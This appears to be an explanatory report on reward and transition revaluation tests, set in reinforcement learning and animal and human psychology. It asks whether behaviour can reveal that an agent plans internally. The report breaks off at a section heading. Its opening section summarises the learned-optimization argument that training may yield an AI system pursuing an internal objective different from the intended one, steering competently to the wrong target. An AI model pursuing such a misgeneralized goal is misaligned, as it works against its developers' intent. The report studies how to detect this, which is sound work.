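# Reward revaluation and local-change adaptation tests for model-based behavior in deep agents

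## Model-free, model-based and planning: the terms and a small example

Reward revaluation and local-change adaptation tests are experiments on agents that learn, whether animals or computer programs. An experimenter trains an agent in an environment, then changes a reward, or which places lead to which, in one part of it. The agent experiences only that part after the change, and the experimenter checks whether it behaves correctly everywhere. Psychologists first ran such experiments on rats, and *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a measure for artificial agents (LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation). All versions address whether one can tell from behavior alone if a trained agent plans internally, working out what its options lead to before choosing one, or only repeats what was rewarded in training.

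The question matters to AI safety because some researchers argue that systems that search over outcomes are more dangerous than systems that only react. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented within it. Training might produce such a system unintentionally, and its objective might differ from the one the programmers trained it on. The paper's example is a maze agent rewarded for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. In mazes with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may steer to the red objects as competently as it once steered to doors. A system that only reacts can fail there too, but on this argument it would not work out new routes to the wrong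 target.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, not its behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. Behavior can therefore be evidence that a system plans, but it isn't what makes the system a planner. Even knowing for certain whether a system plans would not settle the safety question, since Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

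### The terms

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is something it can do there. A transition is the resulting move to the next state, and a reward is a number that the environment returns. The theory usually assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A discount, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward for every step the agent has to wait for it. At a discount of 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of its size.

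A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state. A value is the total discounted future reward that the agent can expect from a state, or from taking a particular action in a state. The agent tries to learn a policy that collects as much discounted reward as possible. If its action values are correct, it can follow such a policy by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

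In a small example environment, the agent starts in state S and can go left to L or right to R. L leads only to X, and R leads only to Y. The reward is 4 at X, 2 at Y and 0 everywhere else, and the episode ends at X or Y. The discount factor is 0.9.

Working backward, X is worth 4 and L is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so going left at S is worth 0.9 × 3.6, which is 0.81 × 4 = 3.24. On the other side Y is worth 2 and R is worth 1.8, and going right at S is worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. The best policy goes left. (These figures count a reward as belonging to the state that pays it, as Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, does in deriving values from expected visits to states. If the agent instead collected the reward on the step into X or Y, both values at S would be larger by the same factor, 1/0.9, and the comparison would come out the same.)

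Model-free learning gets to such numbers directly from experienced rewards, without learning to predict what actions lead to. The standard example is Q-learning, which keeps one stored value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After every step it adjusts the value of the action just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, γ the discount and s′ the state the agent has arrived in. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the step size α sets how far the stored value moves toward the target. This is a one-step rule because the target uses only the next reward and the stored value of the next state. Suppose all values start at 0 and α is 1. On its first trip to the left the agent learns that X is worth 4, but L and S gain nothing because the states after them still had a value of 0 when the agent passed through. The second trip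 raises L to 3.6 and the third raises the value of going left at S to 3.24, so value moves back from the reward one state per trip.

This kind of learning requires little computation when the agent chooses an action, but a lot of experience beforehand. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's robot hand, whose controller needed 100 years of simulated data to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube.

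The usual remedy is a world model, a learned predictor of the next state, and often the reward, that follows an action. In the small environment, the world model is a short list: left from S leads to L, right from S leads to R, L leads to X, R leads to Y, X gives a reward of 4, and Y gives a reward of 2. Planning means using a world model to compare the consequences of possible actions. Murphy distinguishes two kinds. In decision-time planning, the agent searches through possible futures from its current state whenever it has to act. In background planning, it uses the model between actions to generate imagined experience, improves its policy or values from that experience, and then acts on them directly. Decision-time planning can use a new reward function without retraining the model, but it is slow because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with search depth. With four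 actions in every state, a search ten steps deep has about a million action sequences to compare. In Jensen's simulations on a small grid, the planning agent needed fewer episodes than the Q-learner to find a good policy, but far more computing time per episode.

### A reward changes at X

As long as the environment stays fixed, you can't tell from an agent's behavior which method it uses. An agent that looks up the values 3.24 and 1.62 goes left, and so does one that traces both paths through a world model.

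Now the reward at X drops from 4 to 1, and every episode starts at L, so the agent repeatedly walks to X and never visits S. With a step size of one half, the Q-learner lowers the value of X from 4 to 2.5, then 1.75, then 1.375 over three visits. The value of L lags one visit behind, staying at 3.6 on the first visit and then dropping to 2.925 and 2.25. With enough visits, the values of X and L settle at their correct levels, 1 and 0.9. The value of left at S does not change, because the Q-learner updates it only when the agent goes left from S.

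| | Before the change | After it, correct values | After it, Q-learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of X | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Value of L | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Value of left at S | 3.24 | 0.81 | 3.24 |
| Value of right at S | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Choice at S | left | right | left |

Back at S, the Q-learner compares 3.24 with 1.62, goes left and collects 1 where it could have had 2. Its table is now inconsistent, since it holds 0.9 for L and 3.24 for the step that leads there, but nothing in the rule looks for inconsistencies. Model-free methods that pass credit back over several states at once would not help either, because they pass it only along the path the agent has just walked, and that path began at L. The agent has to make the mistake in order to unlearn it. Each trip to the left moves the stored value some way toward 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and with a step size of 0.1 it takes eleven trips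 before left drops below 1.62. (The LoCA regret puts a number on this sort of extra training.)

An agent that recomputes its choice from a world model avoids this problem. Its visits to X change one entry in the list, the reward at X, from 4 to 1. The next time it is at S, it calculates 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 for going left through L to X and 1.62 for going right through R to Y, so it goes right. It has not taken the step from S to L since the change and does not need to, because it combines its old knowledge that left leads to L with its new knowledge of the reward at X when it computes its choice.

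It would be convenient if a right turn at S proved that such a computation had taken place at S. It does not, and a modest addition to the Q-learner shows why. Give it a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which it keeps learning, with each entry recording a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. Between actions the agent draws entries from the store and applies the one-step rule to them as though the steps had just happened. The entry for going left from S, recorded in the first phase, is still there: no reward, next state L. When the agent replays it after the second phase, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because the value of L is now 0.9. Eleven replays at a step size of 0.1 bring left below 1.62, just as eleven real trips would have done, and further replays take it on down to 0.81. (This assumes that the store drops the old record of X paying 4.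 If it kept that record, replay would also pull the value of X back up.)

When this agent next reaches S, it looks up two action values and takes the action with the larger one, without any lookahead. The Q-learner that chose wrongly used the same procedure, but this agent's values are right because it corrected them before returning to S.

Whether that replay counts as planning depends on whether a store of past steps counts as a world model, and there are good reasons to think it does. In 1990 Richard Sutton gave the name Dyna to a family of agents that learn a world model as they act and use it, alongside real experience, to improve their values and policy. Jensen allows the model in such an agent to be just a memory buffer. Murphy points out that if the environment is deterministic and the model is a table, sampling one step from the model at a state the agent has already visited is equivalent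 to replaying the recorded step. On this view the replaying agent plans in the background. But if its table is frozen after the replay, the agent only looks up entries in it and does no search of the kind that worries Hubinger and colleagues. Other shortcuts also pass this particular test, including the successor representation, which stores how often the agent can expect to visit each future state and multiplies those figures by the current rewards.

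The example stores its values in a table, where changing one value leaves the others alone. In a neural network the values share parameters, so training on the steps from L to X can also raise or lower the stored value of going left at S. A network might therefore turn right at S because it happens to represent S and L similarly, without combining the new experience with the knowledge that left leads to L.

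### Three things that "model-based" can describe

The replaying agent is hard to classify because "model-based" can describe the algorithm that trained an agent, the agent's behavior, or the computation it runs when it acts.

In the first sense, a training algorithm is model-based if it learns the transitions and rewards and derives a policy from them, which can be checked from its design. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"? (2025)* observes that the location of the world model in such a system is known, since the designers either supplied the model or specified the module that learns it.

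Van Seijen and colleagues set out to measure behavior, and they designed their test to apply to any learning method, whatever the method does internally. They identify model-based behavior by how quickly a new observation changes the policy throughout the state space. By this standard, an agent's behavior is model-based if it changes everywhere it should as soon as the agent observes a local change. They acknowledge that very different internal processes may generate similar behavior.

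The sense that refers to internal computation is the hardest to establish, and the safety argument depends on it. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery? (2026)* lists what to look for in an agent that has to push boxes onto targets. The items include internal representations from which consequences several steps ahead can be decoded, a plan that the agent refines over rounds of internal computation, and revision of that plan when the current route is blocked or inferior. Every item concerns what happens in the network before it outputs an action.

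An agent's success or adaptation does not reliably show whether it has a model or plans with one. *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (Patsantzis, 2025) uses a solver that plans with a model to train a controller that has no model and cannot plan. On randomly generated mazes and on maps of lakes with wide open areas, the controller solved every navigation problem that the solver solved, so success on those maps does not distinguish the two. The result leaves open how the controller would respond to a change it experienced only locally, because two agents can solve the same fixed problems without adapting equally well. MuZero learns a model and searches with it at every move, but van Seijen and colleagues still found its adaptation to a local change fairly far from ideal.

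Conversely, an algorithm with no world model might produce a network that plans, so the type of training algorithm does not reveal what the trained network computes. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that a sufficiently expressive network trained by ordinary Q-learning could learn, by itself, an algorithm similar to TreeQN, an agent whose designers built a tree search into the computation of its action values. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* cites later reports of model-free training producing what look like internal representations of the world, although a network can have such a representation without searching through it. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking? (2025)* presents a theoretical model in which an agent trained without a world model can learn to take "thinking" steps, which change its internal state but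 not the environment, because they improve the action it eventually chooses. This happens only if the agent's initial policy already contains useful sub-policies for those steps to trigger.

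## Outcome devaluation and latent learning in animals

Psychologists in the early twentieth century had only a rat's behavior from which to judge whether it learns with a model. They agreed that a hungry rat that runs a maze once a day enters fewer blind alleys as the days pass and reaches the food sooner, but they disagreed about why. Stimulus-response theorists held that learning strengthens connections between what the rat senses at each point and the movement it makes there. Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, thought that the rat forms something like a map of the maze and uses it to choose its route. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of the research that followed, begins its history with this dispute.

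Tolman also saw that watching rats run the same maze could not show what kind of map they had. A rat might have a narrow map, with a single path from start to food, or a broad one that includes the surroundings. The difference appears only when the experimenter moves the start or alters a route, just as the agents in the small example differed only after a change.

### Learning a maze without food

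In 1929 Blodgett, also at Berkeley, published the first experiment on what he called latent learning, which is learning that does not show in behavior until the animal has a reason to use it. Three groups of rats ran a six-unit maze once a day. One group found food at the end every time. The other two found none at first and ate in their home cages about two hours later. One of these groups first found food in the maze on day 3 and the other on day 7. Their errors (entries into blind alleys) hardly fell until then, but dropped sharply on the days right after the first food.

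Tolman and Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with larger groups and a maze of fourteen T-shaped units. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* plots their three groups of hungry rats over 22 days: one that always found food, one that never did, and one that found it only from day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on Tolman and Honzik's data, shows that on day 12, after one run with food, the late-fed group did as well as the group that had found food every day.

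One fed run would not be enough for the one-step Q-learner. It passes value back one state per trip, so it would need about fourteen fed runs in this maze before the food influenced its choice at the first junction. That makes it a poor model of the rats, but other learners could still fit. A learner that passes credit back along its whole path could have improved at every junction after day 11, although it would also have credited the wrong turns of that run. A learner that replayed its stored steps during the 24 hours between runs could have improved in the same way. The first ten days were also not entirely without reward, since leaving the maze is probably pleasant for a rat, and the unfed groups did improve a little.

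Spence and Lippitt avoided most of these objections. They used a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of the right arm and food at the end of the left. During training the rats were neither hungry nor thirsty, and ran because the experimenters returned them afterward to a cage with other animals. Each rat made two trips to each side every day for seven days, so neither turn brought more reward than the other. Then the experimenters made half the rats hungry and half thirsty. On the first trial after this change, most of the hungry rats went left to the food and most of the thirsty rats went right to the water. No rat had yet eaten or drunk in the maze while hungry or thirsty, so direct reward for the correct turn cannot explain these choices.

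Detour experiments change the routes to the food but not the food itself. Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer (2017) describe one in *The detour problem in a stochastic environment*. Tolman and Honzik let rats learn three paths of different lengths to the same food, then blocked the shortest and recorded which path the rats took instead. The rats found the detour quickly and with few errors, and Tolman and Honzik concluded that only goal-directed behavior could explain this.

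The position of the block determines how well a detour test can distinguish a rat with a map from one that has only stored a value for each path. If the block closes only the shortest of three paths, a rat without a map can still choose correctly by taking the path with the second-highest value. If it closes a stretch that the two shorter paths share, that rat will try the second path and meet the block again, while a rat that knows where the paths join will go straight to the third. In this report's terms, this is transition revaluation, because the rewards stay the same but one state no longer leads to the next. Karl Lashley had reported a more striking case in 1929, though only in passing and for only a couple of rats. After learning a covered maze, they pushed up the lid near the start, climbed out, ran across the top to the food box and climbed back in.

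### Making the food worthless

Outcome devaluation, which removes a reward's value, is a closer precursor of the reward revaluation test than latent learning, which usually involves adding something the animal wants. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then taught the rats to avoid one of the two foods.

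| | Training | Devaluation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental group | Pressing earns food A; food B comes free | Aversion to food A | Lever present, no food |
| Control group | Pressing earns food A; food B comes free | Aversion to food B | Lever present, no food |

Rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed the lever less than rats with an aversion to the free food. The result held when the two foods came on separate days and when they alternated within a session. If training had only strengthened the rats' tendency to press when they saw the lever, both groups should have pressed equally often.

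Researchers usually create the aversion by letting the rat eat the food and then injecting lithium chloride, which makes it sick. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* (Nelson and Killcross, 2013) is a modern example. The rats first had two training sessions in which every lever press earned a reward. In three further sessions, a reward became available every 30 seconds on average, and the rats earned 120 in all. On each of the next three days, the rats received 40 free rewards, and immediately afterward half were injected with lithium chloride and the rest with salt water. A day later, they had a ten-minute test in which pressing the lever earned nothing. The next day, they could earn the reward again for fifteen minutes, and in one of the experiments they also had free access to it the day after that.

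The most important control is to test without reward, which psychologists call an extinction test. If pressing still produced the food, a rat would press, taste something it now disliked and press less, as any model-free learner can. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, for instance pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. They then made half the rats sick right after drinking it and the other half six hours later, too late to produce an aversion. In the test without sugar water, the aversion had no effect on the first action. When the actions earned sugar water again, both groups started at similar rates, but the rats with the aversion soon cut back on both actions. A test with the reward present would have mixed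 this new learning with whatever the rats knew beforehand.

Pressing fades in every group because the test leaves the food out. Suppose a Q-learner starts the test with a value of 1 for pressing and a step size of 0.1, and each press is a complete episode. After ten unrewarded presses the value is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, whether or not the food has become worthless. The evidence of sensitivity to devaluation is therefore the difference between the groups, which should be zero throughout the test for such a learner.

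Devaluing the food away from the lever serves the same purpose. As long as the rat never presses during that phase, neither sickness nor spoiled food can punish a press. Adams and Dickinson's second food controls for the possibility that sickness makes rats less active or makes them dislike the training box. Their control rats had also acquired an aversion, and later tests in which the rats could earn food again confirmed that it was about as strong as the other rats' aversion.

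Many experimenters now use satiety instead of sickness. They let the animal eat its fill of the training food just before one test, and of a different food before a test on another day. Comparing the two days separates the effect of losing interest in one food from the effect of being full.

The remaining two checks matter most when pressing does not change, since the animal may not have acquired the aversion. A reacquisition test, in which pressing earns the food again, normally shows whether it has, because an animal that dislikes the food soon stops working for it. This test did not detect the aversion in one of Nelson and Killcross's experiments. Rats given amphetamine before training, and a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor during it, kept pressing in the extinction test and even in the reacquisition test. Only the consumption test, with the food freely available, showed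 that they had acquired the aversion.

### How much training makes a habit

Psychologists call an action goal-directed if devaluing its outcome reduces it, and a habit if it does not. In 1982 Adams reported that the same lever press could be either, depending on training. After devaluation, rats with moderate training pressed less, while rats with extended training kept pressing. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) interprets the moderately trained rats' behavior as model-based reinforcement learning and the overtrained rats' behavior as model-free, as do many computational researchers.

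The amounts of training give a rough idea of when the change occurs. Nelson and Killcross chose 120 rewards because earlier work had shown that normal rats remain sensitive at that point. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, estimates that about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit when the rat is free to press throughout a long session. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found the change in mice whose heads were held still while they pressed a lever for a sweet drink, which became available every 30 seconds on average. Mice trained for two days pressed less after filling up on the training flavor than after filling up on another flavor, while mice trained for seven days pressed about equally after both.

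The amount of training does not fully explain why habits form. Bouton's laboratory trained rats to press a lever only while a 30-second tone was on, and after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses the rats were still sensitive to devaluation. Only about half of the tones had brought food. When every tone brought at least one reward, with the total number of rewards kept equal, a habit did form. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to an action once its reward is fully predictable. This does not hold for every cue, because when the cue was the insertion of the lever into the box, habits formed whether or not the reward was predictable.

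Dickinson had offered another explanation in 1985. On many schedules a reward becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster earns little more. Once a rat presses at a steady rate, it no longer experiences any connection between how much it presses and how much it eats, and Dickinson proposed that losing this experience turns pressing into a habit. Even limited training should then produce habits on a schedule where the connection is weak, and he reported that it did favor them. The title of Rescorla and Colwill's 1985 paper, *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, contradicts Adams's finding.

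Keramati and colleagues show how one mechanism could produce both outcomes. In their model the animal stores an estimate of each action's value, together with its uncertainty. It can also work out the exact value from a world model, but that takes time. It does so for action a only when

VPI(a) > R̄τ

where VPI(a), the value of perfect information, is the reward it expects to gain by knowing the exact value, τ is the time the calculation takes, and R̄ is the average reward it earns per unit of time. Long practice with one clearly superior action leaves little doubt about what to do, so the gain falls below the cost and the animal relies on stored values. If two actions are worth the same, their estimates keep overlapping however long the training lasts. The animal keeps calculating and stays sensitive to devaluation. This is a simulation that reproduces the pattern, so it doesn't establish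 that rats weigh time against accuracy in this way.

Insensitivity to devaluation can also appear early in training. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017) tested rats after 2, 8, 16 and 31 daily sessions, and only the rats with 16 sessions pressed less after eating their fill of the training food. By this test alone, the rats with 2 sessions and those with 31 both had a habit. But they behaved differently in a second test, which offered the trained lever and an unfamiliar one side by side. Rats with 2 sessions pressed the two levers about equally, while rats with 31 pressed almost only the trained one. Other laboratories have found sensitivity after much less training, and Iguchi and colleagues suggest that their albino rats may learn slowly. Their result at 31 sessions also comes from only ten rats (p = 0.18), too few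 to exclude a real effect of devaluation.

In people, overtraining has mostly failed to produce habits. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) found that people who had practiced a key press for one day pressed less once they had eaten enough of the snack it earned, while people who had practiced for three days did not. Three later studies did not reproduce the difference. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) tested for it again in *The evaluation of devaluation*, with 107 people and with money instead of snacks. Each key earned a picture of a diamond or a gold bar, both worth money, until participants read that one of the two would now reduce their payment. Participants cut back on the devalued key to a similar extent whether they had two blocks of training or twelve. If anything, more training helped them adjust, since 40 of the 52 people with more training fell into the group that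 adjusted strongly, compared with 31 of the 55 with less.

### From a drop in pressing to knowledge of the outcome

The conclusion that a sensitive animal knows what its action produces rests on an argument with two main premises:

1. Since the food lost its value, no press has led to the food or to sickness, so nothing has punished pressing.
2. The food is now worth less to the animal than it was in training.
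3. Therefore, if the animal presses less than a control animal, the change must pass through stored knowledge of the outcome.

The experimenter can guarantee that nothing has punished the lever press itself, but it is harder to keep the bad experience away from everything near the lever. Rats usually eat the food from the same dispenser during devaluation as in training, so the dispenser itself can become unpleasant. Nelson and Killcross recorded visits to the dispenser as well as presses. In the same ten-minute test, rats that had received only amphetamine before training visited the dispenser less after devaluation but pressed the lever as much as ever, so they passed the devaluation test on one behavior and failed it on the other.

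In the 1990s, Balleine and Dickinson found that pairing a food with sickness from lithium chloride often did not reduce rats' lever pressing for it. Pressing fell only in rats that had tasted the food again after the sickness and could learn that they now disliked it, which Balleine and Dickinson called incentive learning. Rescorla, however, saw pressing fall without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the distance between the action and the food. When rats had to perform two actions in sequence to get sugar water, sickness alone reduced the second action, but the first fell only after the rats had tasted the sugar water again. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports the same requirement for hunger: rats that were no longer hungry pressed less only if they had already eaten the pellets in that state. A rat that keeps pressing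 may therefore know which food the lever produces but not yet know that it dislikes that food.

The experiments with people have the same weakness, since some of those who kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill may have wanted it for later. In Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' data, people who rated the devalued picture as less unpleasant also tended to reduce their pressing less (a rank correlation of 0.32). The researchers found weaker correlations in the same direction when they reanalyzed two of the failed replications. They interpret much of the apparent habit as a sensible effort to get something the participants still wanted.

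Even when both premises hold, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Balleine and colleagues attribute the drop in the action nearest the food to a Pavlovian process, in which signals associated with the food become less attractive once the food is devalued. This process requires the animal to know about the outcome, but not that the action causes it. Rescorla's design partly addresses this problem. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another, and after he devalued one food, they mainly reduced the action that had earned it. The test also can't establish when the animal does the calculation, because a day usually passes between the last sickness and the test. That is long enough for an animal to revise a stored value by replaying old experience, as the Q-learner with a replay buffer did. And because a press is normally only a step or two from the food, even a rat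 that calculates during the test needs to look only that far ahead, whereas the hungry rats in a fourteen-unit maze had to work out a long route.

An animal whose pressing doesn't change after devaluation may still know what the pressing produces. Two findings count against the traditional view, described by Smith and Graybiel (2014) in *Investigating habits*, that a habit is a reflex without any representation of its outcome. Bouton reports that rats with an established habit became sensitive to devaluation again after unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings, and therefore thinks that habit learning suppresses knowledge of the outcome without erasing it. Manusky and colleagues inhibited the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that rodents need for habits, in overtrained mice. Those mice pressed less for the devalued drink, as mice with two days of training had done.

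## Reward changes, transition changes and the successor representation

Adams and Dickinson changed what a food was worth to their rats, while Tolman and Honzik blocked a path and left the food unchanged. An agent may adapt to one of these changes and not the other, so saying only that it adapts to change is too vague, and the tests need separate names.

In reward revaluation, the experimenter changes the reward at a later state, and the agent must change its earlier choices without retracing the path. Outcome devaluation and latent learning both have this form. In transition revaluation, the rewards stay the same but a state now leads somewhere else, as in a detour experiment. Policy revaluation also changes a reward, but at a state that the agent could have reached and had learned not to choose. To benefit from the change, the agent must choose differently both at the start and later in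 the path.

A planner with an accurate world model can handle all of these changes, while the one-step Q-learner can handle none. An agent that Peter Dayan proposed in 1993 falls between them. It stores its predictions of where it will go separately from its predictions of the reward there.

### A table of future visits

The successor representation is a table M with a row for each state the agent might be in and a column for each state it might visit later. An entry is the expected number of future visits, discounted by how far off they are:

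M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

The sum runs over time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The term 1(sₜ = s′) is 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the paths that the current policy produces. Multiplying the expected visits by the rewards gives the value of a state:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

The sum runs over all states s′, and R(s′) is the reward at s′ (R alone still names a state in the small environment). In their review *Predictive representations*, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) start counting at the next state, which leaves the agent's present position out of the sum.

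To choose between actions, the agent keeps one row per action. With a discount of 0.9, the rows it needs in the small environment are these:

| | S | L | R | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left at S | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Right at S | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| L | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Only X and Y give any reward, so left at S has value 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 and right has value 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, the same as before.

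The agent can learn M with a temporal-difference rule, which moves each prediction toward what the agent has just observed plus its own prediction from the next state:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α [ 1ₛ + γ M(s′, ·) − M(s, ·) ]

The dot means that the rule updates the whole row at once, and 1ₛ is a row with a 1 in the column for s and 0 elsewhere. This is the Q-learner's rule with a visit in place of a reward and without the maximum over actions. It is also slow in the same way. If M starts at zero and α is 1, the agent needs three trips before the row for left at S includes X. The agent learns the reward of each state separately, when it visits that state.

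M also follows directly from the one-step transitions. Let T(s, s′) be the probability that the agent moves from s to s′ in one step under its policy. The matrix product of T with itself gives the probabilities after two steps, and so on, so

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Carvalho and colleagues describe M as a compiled form of the transition matrix, in which the individual steps are no longer available. Strictly, anyone holding an exact M could invert it and recover T, but an agent that only multiplies M by rewards never does so.

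### A new reward at X, then a swap behind L and R

Suppose again that the reward at X drops from 4 to 1 while every episode starts at L. The agent updates only its stored reward for X. Back at S, it computes 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 for left and 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 for right, so it turns right on its first attempt, whereas the Q-learner turned left after the same experience.

Suppose the reward at X is 4 again, but L now leads to Y and R leads to X. The agent starts some episodes at L and some at R, never at S, until the rows for L and R are correct. The rows for S don't change, because the rule updates a state's rows only when the agent leaves that state.

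| | Correct value after the swap | Value computed from M |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| R | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Left at S | 1.62 | 3.24 |
| Right at S | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| Choice at S | right | left |

The agent goes left and collects 2 when it could have collected 4. A planner with a one-step world model would have updated two transitions in its model (L now leads to Y, and R leads to X) and gone right.

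An agent using the successor representation adapts more easily to a new reward than to a new transition. A new reward at state X changes only one entry in the reward vector and leaves the successor matrix M unchanged. A new transition out of state L changes the correct rows of M for every state from which the agent passes through L, but the agent has corrected only the rows for states it has visited since the change.

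The distance between the choice and the change also matters. An agent that kept M only for states and looked one step ahead when choosing would compute at S that L is now worth 1.8 and R 3.6, and would pass. One step of lookahead would also let a learner with stored state values pass the reward test. To detect either agent, an experimenter has to place the change more than one step beyond the choice.

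### A reward off the usual path

A test of policy revaluation needs a second exit from L, leading to a new state Z. The rewards are 1 at X, 2 at Y and 0 at Z. The agent learns to turn right at S, and to take the exit to X whenever it is at L. Its successor representation row for turning left at S therefore contains 0.81 for X and 0 for Z.

Then Z starts to pay 5, and the agent learns this by starting a few episodes there. The best plan is now to go left and take the exit to Z, which is worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05. But the agent values left at 0.81 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 0.81 and right at 1.62, so it turns right. It has stored the new reward correctly, but multiplies it by a predicted number of visits that comes from its old policy.

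If the agent had learned M while wandering at random, the answer would have been different. Taking each exit from L half the time puts 0.405 in the columns for both X and Z. Left is then worth 0.405 × 1 + 0.405 × 5 = 2.43, and the agent goes left. Whether the formula passes the test therefore depends on how the agent behaved while learning M. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) uses the successor representation to account for this kind of dependence in latent learning. Because of this dependence, values after an ordinary reward change are not always exact. Carvalho and colleagues call them a good first guess, since the agent may still need to revise its policy and then M.

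### Which agents pass which test

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) reports these comparisons in simulated mazes. In the latent-learning maze, the agent first explored at random, then learned of a reward by being placed on it repeatedly. In the detour maze, it learned a path to a reward, then learned of a barrier by being placed beside it. For policy revaluation, a larger reward appeared in a corner that the agent had learned to move away from.

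| Agent | Reward | Transition | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored state values, one step of lookahead | fails | fails | fails |
| M learned by the temporal-difference rule | passes | fails | fails |
| M recomputed from one-step transitions at each choice | passes | passes | fails |
| M with ample replay | passes | passes | passes |
| M with little replay | passes | fails | fails |
| Q-learning with ample replay | passes | passes | passes |
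| Q-learning with little replay | fails | fails | fails |

Russek and colleagues found no parameter settings that allowed an agent to pass a test it had failed.

The agent that recomputes M has a one-step model of its transitions, but it still fails policy revaluation because it combines that model with a record of how it used to act. A full planner instead takes the best action at each state it considers, regardless of what it did there before. Having a world model therefore does not guarantee a pass, because the result also depends on what the agent computes with the model.

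The second row of the table limits what the animal experiments in the previous section can establish. A rat that stops pressing for a devalued food may not have stored which state follows which action, because stored expected visits to each state would produce the same drop. It may not have searched through possible futures either, since an agent with M evaluates an action by one weighted sum, without simulating any steps. Reward revaluation alone therefore cannot distinguish a one-step world model from stored predictions of future visits. Russek and colleagues think M alone cannot explain animal behavior, based on the detour experiments, where the transitions changed.

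### People cope better with new rewards than with new routes

In 2017, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues published two experiments that tested for this difference in people. In the first, 58 participants watched sequences of pictures that ended in money. State 1 led to state 3, then to state 5 and $10, while state 2 led to state 4, then to state 6 and $1. After learning both sequences, participants saw only the later parts, starting at state 3 or state 4. In some games, the rewards at states 5 and 6 had changed places. In others, state 3 now led to state 6 and state 4 to state 5. Either change makes state 2 the better starting point. Participants rated their preference between states 1 and 2 on a continuous scale before and after the change, and the score was the shift toward the newly better start. Each person played eight games with each type of change and four control games with no change.

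Scores were higher after reward changes than after transition changes (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). They were far higher after transition changes than in the control games (t(57) = 9.05, p < 0.001), where preferences did not shift reliably. In standard deviations of the within-person differences, the first gap is about 0.4 and the second about 1.2. So people mostly managed transition revaluation, but less well and more slowly than reward revaluation.

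In the second experiment, participants made choices instead of only watching, steering a figure through the rooms of a castle. The experimenters kept the 88 of 115 participants who had learned the best route in every condition. In the single test choice, the odds of switching to the correct first move were a little under half as high after a transition change as after a reward change, and about half as high after a policy change. All three changes produced far more switching than the control condition.

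The Q-learner should fail every condition equally and the planner should pass every condition equally, so neither predicts this pattern. A weighted mixture of the two would lower all scores by the same amount, so it does not predict the pattern either. An agent with only M should fail completely on transition changes. The experimenters therefore fitted a mixture of M and a full planner, which reproduced the scores. They suggested that the planner's slower computation explains the longer response times.

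People might instead always plan but learn new transitions more slowly than new rewards. The policy condition tested this by changing only rewards, so a planner who learned rewards quickly should have done as well there as after an ordinary reward change. People did about as badly as they did after a transition change, which counts against this explanation.

### Where the partial success could come from

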